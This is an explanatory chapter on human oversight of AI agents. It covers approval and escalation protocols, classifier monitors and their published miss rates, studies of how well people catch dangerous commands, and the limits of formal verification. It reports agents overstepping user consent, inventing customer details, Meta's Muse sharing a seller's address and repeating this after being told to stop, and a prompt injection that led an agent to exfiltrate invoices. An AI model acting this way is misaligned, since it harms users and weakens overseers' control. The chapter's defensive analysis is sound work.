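#### Suspend the action

The monitor stores the call instead of passing it to the database. Under Sato's protocol, the controlling software then rejects every change the agent attempts in that session until a person decides, although the agent may still read and plan. The shop's own rule lets the agent continue with work that the question doesn't affect. Sato's version is easier to enforce because nobody has to determine which work the question affects, but a single tax question at 11:00 p.m. could keep the agent from making changes all night.

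#### Show the person what will happen

The owner needs to see the exact call, the name on the account, and the number of orders that would be deleted with the account. The harness should get these details from the stored call and the database, because the agent's summary might be wrong. Many databases can run a deletion provisionally, report how many rows it affects, and cancel it. The agent's reasons can appear underneath, labelled as the agent's. Sato's request also includes the current state of what the agent wants to change and the actions that approval would make available.

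#### Bind the approval to the action

The harness stores a record like this:

```
Request 7:  delete_account(41)
            account record version 18, 14 orders
            answer by 3:30, valid for one deletion
```

When the owner approves request 7, the monitor compares this record with the call it is about to run. If the agent has switched to account 42, the approval doesn't apply. If the customer placed an order at 3:10, the account record is now version 19, and the owner has to review the request again before the call can run.

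In Sato's protocol, the person's digital signature covers the request's number, their identity, the decision and the time, but not the action. The action is described in the request, which the controlling software signs separately. Anyone relying on the approval therefore has to check both signatures and compare the agent's action with the one in the request. The person's signature alone would prove only that they approved a request with a particular number. The comparison is also only as exact as the request's description. "Delete the duplicate account", for example, could mean either of two accounts.

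#### Resume or refuse

If the owner approves, the harness runs the stored call itself and doesn't ask the agent to send it again. It should mark the approval as used before it contacts the database. Otherwise, if it crashes after the action but before marking the approval, it could repeat the action after a restart, which for a refund would mean paying the customer twice. If it crashes after marking the approval but before the deletion, it has to check the database or ask the owner again.

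Sato's protocol allows six answers: approve, approve with constraints, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, ask for more time, or approve a larger budget. Most requests have no simple "no", so an owner who only wanted to keep account 41 would have to name another action or end the night's work. The shop should add a plain refusal. If a policy rule forbids the deletion, the protocol blocks it even after a person has approved it, which is a good safeguard against hurried approvals on a phone.

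#### Treat silence as a refusal

Sato's protocol gives each person at least 60 seconds to answer a request and lets them ask for more time once. If they don't answer, the request can go to the next person on a list. If nobody on the list answers, the software suspends the work by default, but it can be set to end the session instead.

However, one setting lets the software approve the action if the person doesn't answer in time. Sato forbids this for high-value actions and for requests that a policy rule triggered, and the policy check still applies. Even so, the setting treats a missing answer as approval, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the shop owner has no good reason to use it.

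At 3:30 the shop's harness enters HALT and discards request 7. If the owner wakes at 7:00 and taps "approve", nothing gets deleted. Sato's protocol likewise rejects an answer to a request that is no longer open, including a second copy of an answer already used.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Everything in that escalation follows fixed rules. A rule that `delete_account` needs approval gives the same result every time, and a programmer can check it by reading the code. Applying the rules is also fast, taking less than ten microseconds per decision in Tallam's prototype of the decision software.

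Rules work less well when permission depends on what somebody meant. If the owner asks the agent to "clean up old branches", she may or may not want it to delete branches on the shared server. A fixed rule can require her approval for every such deletion or allow them all. A classifier, here a language model that labels each action as allowed or blocked, can base its label on whether her request seems to cover that particular deletion.

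But a classifier can allow an action once and block the same action the next time. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the classifier in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. They ran test cases repeatedly to find any with inconsistent results. Inconsistent results usually meant that the classifier's instructions were too vague. A classifier also can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can predict all of a language model's decisions by inspecting it, so its developers have to measure how often it is wrong.

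#### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses both methods, in three tiers:

- The harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands the user has allowed in advance. It sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let too much skip the classifier.
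- It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later.
- The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a sub-agent.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

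Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the output of its tools. Otherwise the agent could mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, and so could instructions in a web page. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the ID came from a query or the agent made it up.

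Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the prose and the output made it worse at catching agents that overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no one is present, the harness ends the session, which prevents further harm but can leave work half finished.

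### How often the classifiers are wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published auto mode's error rates on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

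The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 harmless calls. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, which didn't clearly give permission to overwrite the history on the shared server.

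The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that fit the observed number reasonably well. With *n* = 52 cases, an observed rate of *p* = 9/52, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

```
  p + z²/2n  ±  z · √( p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n² )
  ------------------------------------------   =   0.09 to 0.30
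                  1 + z²/n
```

The true miss rate could therefore plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. This range assumes that the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

The false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds tiny, but harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the real share, so this is only an illustration. In 100,000 calls, auto mode would then produce these results:

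| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

About five in six blocks (400 of 483) would be false alarms. A miss rate of 9% or 30% would hardly change this. The share of dangerous calls matters far more. If 1 in 100 calls were dangerous, only about a third of the blocks would be false alarms.

For a shop agent that makes 300 calls a night, these figures mean roughly one false alarm a night and one missed dangerous call every 20 nights, or every 11 to 36 nights using the ends of the interval. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but a missed call could delete the customer database. Anthropic also says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for critical systems.

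Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

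The 17% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 earlier cases involved agents that were trying to help and went too far. Anthropic has also made some decisions independent of the user's wording. The classifier is now meant to refuse any action that sends private data outside, even if the user asks for it. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

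Cursor's classifier can open files before allowing or blocking an action, which helps with a command like `python script.py`, whose effects depend on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. The 4% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Cursor's figure counts correct blocks as well as false alarms and excludes actions that other rules had already allowed. Cursor doesn't report how many blocks were wrong or how many dangerous actions got through, though it tested for both kinds of error on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on artificial cases.

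Both companies sell the products they report on, and Anthropic is also the source for Apollo's results. Their figures are useful for understanding the designs, but an independent test on the kind of work the shop does would be better evidence for the owner.

### Blocking an action and finishing the job

A monitor that blocked everything would have a perfect safety record, so the owner needs the safe success rate to tell whether a monitor is useful. This rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

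Suppose an agent without a monitor attempts 100 jobs and completes 60, breaking a rule in 10 of them. Its safe success rate is 50%. A monitor would block all 10 violations, but it would also block a harmless action in 6 of the other 50 completed jobs. The rate would fall to 44% if the agent gave up after every block and rise to 60% if it always found a safe way to continue. The monitor improves the rate only if the agent safely completes more than 6 of the 16 blocked jobs.

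Blocking can also begin before a task starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that predict which permissions a task needs. A version of Claude Haiku withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and a smaller model trained for the purpose did so in 21%. The trained model also granted permissions that tasks didn't need. When these unneeded permissions were weighted by severity, database read access made up 34% of the total.

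*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after an agent's action is blocked. It used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written rules. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acted either directly or with a verifier that checked each action first. One verifier looked for general mistakes, and another also had the company's safety rules. The same model served as both agent and verifier. Three runs of every combination produced 2,970 conversations.

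The best-known result is that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions, but this figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks only. Safe success rates were very low everywhere:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
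| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Blocking does not seem to explain the agents' low completion rates, which were no better without a verifier. The models completed only 5% to 29% of the tasks, safely or unsafely. They succeeded in 21.3% of the conversations without any rejection or technical error, and only slightly less often (18.7%) when there was a rejection but no technical error. The rate was lower when technical errors occurred, at 13.1% without a rejection and 7.7% with one. The verifiers' clearest drawback was the extra computing, because they at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

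The intercepted share also probably omits most of the violations that mattered. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe", and the test system accepted the name. Sah and colleagues' audit found invented details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, with all three designs combined. A verifier that had stopped 94% of these violations could not have left so many.

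Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rates to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. Judging by the original figures, the more likely causes are models that could rarely do the tasks and violations that the verifier missed. To measure how much blocking itself lowers success, somebody would need to repeat the experiment with agents that can do most of the tasks. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program check that every identifier in a tool call came from an earlier tool result. This would catch an invented order number without relying on a language model's judgement.

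A monitor also needs a rule for repeated blocks. After three rejections in a row, Sah and colleagues' system let the agent's last proposal through so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 conversations and barely affected the results, but a monitor protecting a real database must not let a rejected action through. In those conversations, the verifier rejected all three proposals for the same reason, so more attempts would probably not have helped. Auto mode's approach makes more sense because it hands the problem to a person after three blocks in a row.

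A block may be more useful if it comes with better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. The command `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so Caper saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there without a network connection, and gives a language model a list of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

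The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also damaged a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Harm done | Finished safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The middle row comes from a substitute model, so its error rates aren't those of Anthropic's product. The tasks also favour Caper, since its developers built them around effects that a command's text doesn't reveal. The comparison with predicted effects is still informative. When the same model had to predict what a command would do, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

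On 682 tasks from SABER, a test made by other researchers, the Caper monitor reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share of tasks finished safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

The shop could use this method on its test system, where it can easily restore an earlier state. It can't undo a refund or an email to a customer, so those actions still need the owner's approval first.

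## Whether the person who is asked catches mistakes

Once the owner taps "approve", the harness treats the deletion of account 41 as approved, whether or not she has read the request. A specification that ends in "ask a human" therefore depends on the share of the agent's errors that the person catches, which none of its formulas include. This share was *d* in the cost rule for asking.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

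Anthropic published a measurement of this share in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

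The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of them. The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

As a second check behind the classifier, the testers would have caught 6 of its 116 misses and raised the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They might have done better if they had seen only those few requests.

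Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six even at the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have reasonably decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

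The shop owner might check a command more carefully if it were aimed at her own customers' data. The study also covers only one kind of decision, spotting a dangerous command. Its results may not carry over to a question about gift-card tax, where she knows something the agent doesn't. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while making auto mode the default. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

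Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### What a low catch rate does to the cost rule

With the shop's figures of $200 for an error and $5 for an interruption, and the testers' catch rate for *d*, the cost rule favours asking when *p*, the agent's chance of being right, is low enough:

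```
(1 - p) · 0.136 · 200  >  5
 1 - p                 >  5 / 27.2  =  0.184
     p                 <  0.816
```

The threshold below which the agent should ask therefore falls from 0.975 with an infallible owner to about 0.82. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should act without asking, even though one in ten such choices will cost $200, because a $5 question would prevent only $2.72 of damage on average. The threshold is 0.85 at the early catch rate of 17% and 0.50 at the late rate of 5%.

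The errors are still unacceptable, but an approval request is a poor way to prevent them unless something raises *d*. The rule also doesn't let the agent act alone on decisions the owner has reserved for herself, such as merging accounts. If she approves a request without reading it, the harness accepts the approval, but she hasn't really made the decision.

The owner could measure her own *d* the way the study did. The harness would occasionally show her an invented request, such as deleting a regular customer's account, and record her answer without ever carrying out the request. At one invented request a week, even a rough estimate would take a year, but approving just one might change her habits.

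### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The high rate could also mean that few requests are dangerous. If only one in a thousand is, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command. This rate doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want a different one.

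Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in the mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage to files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

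Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own modes and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

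#### From approving to watching

People's habits change as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the start of the agent's work until it stops.)

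Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* questions this, since experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones. Nobody measured how many errors the users missed, but their reasons for interrupting support some of that doubt. About a third of interruptions supplied technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

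The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. Most of its questions therefore drew on what the user knew or wanted, which may be a better use of a person than having them inspect commands. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A model also did the classifying, and the data came from a single company's products.

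### Making requests easier to judge

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents and found that they combine setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The evidence that each of these practices helps people catch mistakes is uneven.

#### Fewer decisions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, safety is highest when the system escalates only some actions. The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose 5 of the shop agent's 100 actions in a night are dangerous and spread evenly. If the harness asks about all 100, and the owner catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, she stops 0.55 dangerous actions on average. If it asks about only 20 actions, including 4 of the dangerous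 ones, and she catches 17% of those, she stops 0.68. Asking less works better here only because the harness picks well, and she still misses most of the dangerous actions.

The results of an independent experiment are less clear-cut. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

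| How permissions worked | Questions per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 | about 40% |

People with standing rules got fewer questions than those who decided everything, yet they blocked less. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Some had chosen "never" instead, so the questions went to the more permissive people, and the approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the other groups'. Still, the result is evidence that asking fewer questions isn't enough.

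The 59.6% also helps balance Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and they answered at most 18 questions. More than a third of the actions they supervised were overreach, which probably kept them alert. In real work, where a bad request may come once a month, people would probably catch a smaller share.

#### Plans

A plan lets the owner judge one large decision instead of thirty small ones. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but these forms didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, to the same extent. The benefit seems to come mostly from preventing bad actions, so the owner still needs some protection if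 the agent departs from the plan or the plan is wrong.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier work on everyday tasks such as booking flights, in which agents did well when they had a good plan and the user stayed involved. Problems arose when a plan looked plausible but was flawed. For example, "Remove duplicate accounts" sounds fine, but the owner may see a problem only after asking how the agent recognises a duplicate.

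#### Consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they see what an action will do. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a request that shows only the last step looks harmless.

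Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design of the request, made 12 decisions each:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

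The improvement from top to bottom is large, but most of it came from giving people more information. The last step only reorganised the facts, and its effect is uncertain. After adjustment, it changed unsafe approvals by −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to +3.8. For violations that ran through several intermediate files, the last two designs did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each. Half of all requests were unsafe, so these rates too are probably better than people would manage in daily work.

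If the owner reached the best design's catch rate of 76%, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below about 0.97, almost the threshold for a perfect reviewer. But reading would take her twice as long as with a short description, and the software that writes the consequence statement has to be right. The monitor built for this purpose detected 89% of violations, so the owner would see no warning about the other 11%. Clearer displays can also create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which an interface had this effect even though it helped people find errors faster.

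#### Approvals that expire

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's reporting on Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in September 2026. Muse agreed with a buyer on a price for a keyboard and sent him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse wrote "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left after 20 minutes.

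Robb at first said he had never allowed Muse to share his address. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had let him choose between giving one-time and standing permission to message buyers, and that he had chosen "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected the agent to ask before it accepted an offer. Mint reports that Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer permission prompt.

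Robb gave permission to send messages, but a message can agree to a price, reveal an address or make an appointment. Apparently the prompt didn't make him aware of this. If the permission had ended with the first buyer, he would have had a second chance to notice, and a separate approval for accepting an offer would have stopped the sale. Robb also had trouble taking the permission back. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports in *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα* that he told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and Muse gave the address to five more people.

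Few designs deal with this problem well. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder. With the setting "Needs approval" on, the Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts or took similar steps without asking, apparently because another model had approved them.

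For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be approving only out of tiredness. They also suggest letting users who refuse say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. This advice is sensible, but neither Salerno and colleagues nor Michael and Roesner tested whether expiring approvals lead to better decisions. Expiry also means the user is asked more often, so the owner should probably reserve it for permissions that could do real damage.

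#### Review afterwards

The owner could let the agent work all night on its own branch and review the changes in the morning. This is reasonable for code that isn't live yet, though people's attention declines here too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that as reviewers of agents' code gained experience, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some may have had good reason to trust the agent more, but if trust were the whole explanation, they should have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. Reviewing the work afterward is also too late if the agent has already sent an address to a stranger.

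### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. It would probably apply to an agent that screens a shop's job applicants, but not to one that repairs the shop's code.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

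- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In other cases, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action.

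These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Having a person approve each action would probably not be enough to comply with the article. A prompt gives the person a chance to refuse, but it doesn't explain the system's limits, reverse a past action or safely stop a half-finished job. If reviewers approve nearly everything by reflex, a regulator could also reasonably doubt that they can oversee the system "effectively". The article requires companies to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not reduce it much. A company might comply without per-action approval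 if its staff can follow the system's work, understand it and stop it in time. No court has settled how the article applies to agents.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues against requiring human approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It says rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Its later figures on missed commands and disabled prompts support this view, although Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that replaces the prompts.

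Supporters of a mandate can point to Yan's experiment, where people who decided on each action blocked more overreach than those with standing rules. They can also argue that a low catch rate is a reason to improve the requests, and that companies have little incentive to do so if the law lets them drop the requests. Approval leaves a record of who authorised an action. Watching the agent is a weak substitute when an action takes a second and nobody can undo it. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, lists timely intervention as one of four conditions for oversight, along with knowledge, observation and control.

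Much of the disagreement depends on which actions the mandate would cover. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, if the shop agent had to ask only about irreversible actions, its 300 calls a night would produce two or three requests, few enough for the owner to read properly. Asking about all 300 would hide those two or three among routine commands, the conditions in which the testers did worst. The evidence favours requiring approval, with the consequences shown, for irreversible actions and for decisions the principal has reserved, and using other checks for the rest.

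## What can be proved about a trained model and what can only be estimated

The owner has decided that every deletion of a customer's account needs her approval. Before she relies on that rule, she might want any of these assurances:

- The model never requests a deletion she hasn't approved.
- The harness never carries one out.
- The model requests one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions.

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never make a forbidden request. The owner can only estimate how often the model makes one, by running tests. A short proof does cover the harness, if four assumptions about the shop's systems are true.

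### Proofs about the network

A trained model is a neural network, a long calculation whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from training. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about the network's output for every input in a limited set. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved such statements about networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and received five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "no conflict". The proof covered a continuous range of distances and speeds, which test flights could only sample.

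A tiny network with two units shows how this works. Its input x can be any number from 0 to 1:

```
a    = max(0, 2x - 1)
b    = max(0, 1 - 2x)
risk = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that the risk score never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges shows only that the score is at most 2. The verifier can then split the inputs at x = 0.5. Because a is always 0 in the lower half and b is always 0 in the upper half, the score never exceeds 1, which proves the statement.

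Splitting can quickly produce too many cases to check. If each of 300 units can be either zero or positive, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter ranges. Leading tools have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to show that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Steve Omohundro has long argued for formal proofs in AI safety, but in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he accepts that this approach probably isn't practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

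Even a faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove, and "the model asks when it should" is hard to define precisely for text. For images, researchers can define a set of similar inputs by limiting how much each pixel changes. But a small change to a text can reverse its meaning, such as removing "don't" from "don't delete account 41". The verifier would need a definition of every text in which the owner has not given permission. That definition would have to include texts where a customer pretends to be her and exclude texts where she gives permission indirectly.

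It is also hard to guarantee that a model will never make a forbidden request. Language models normally pick each piece of text at random according to its probability, and the standard formula gives every piece a probability above zero. Unless the software excludes unlikely pieces, a forbidden request is always possible, even if it is extremely rare.

The owner could choose a narrower statement: if the text contains no approval record for account 41, the model doesn't call `delete_account(41)`. This is exact enough to prove in principle, but a harness can enforce it with a few lines of code, which makes a proof about the network unnecessary.

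### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers see a deeper obstacle in a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

The argument is easy to follow for the shop. Suppose somebody had a checker that could say, for any agent program, whether it would ever delete an account without approval. Take any program P and build this agent around it:

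```
1. Run P in isolation, with no access to the database.
2. If P finishes, delete account 41 without asking.
```

The agent breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard.

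The theorem still allows for a checker that answers "don't know" for some programs and is right about the rest. Questions about how a program is written can also have definite answers. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Similarly, the owner can read the database's settings to find out whether the agent's account has permission to delete records.

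The theorem also matters less for systems with a fixed size. A model with fixed parameters and a limit on the length of its inputs and replies always finishes, so somebody could in principle try every input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) confirms that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems like this. For a single reply, the obstacle is the number of inputs, which makes trying them all infeasible in practice. Even a message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the agent can write and run its own programs, since those could be any programs.

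*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a related limit. If a fixed verifier never certifies a system that breaks the rules, then beyond some level of complexity it will fail to certify even systems that obey them.

That would be a serious problem for a regulator who had to judge every possible AI system, but the shop owner needs to certify only one harness, and she can choose a simple one. Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build guarantees into a system's architecture, including one that it always stops, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. Hasan similarly favours systems that come with their own proof. The owner has already done this on a small scale by limiting her agent's modes to nine arrows that she can check by hand.

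### A proof that ignores the model

Engineers use assume-guarantee arguments to prove things about systems with parts they can't fully analyse. They list what they assume about the parts, then prove what the whole system will do if those assumptions are true. For deletions in the shop, the assumptions are:

1. Every command that could delete a customer's account passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor labels a command `delete(x)` whenever it would delete account x.
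3. The record shows an approval for account x only if the owner gave it.
4. The monitor releases a command labelled `delete(x)` only if the record shows an unused approval for x, and it then marks that approval as used.

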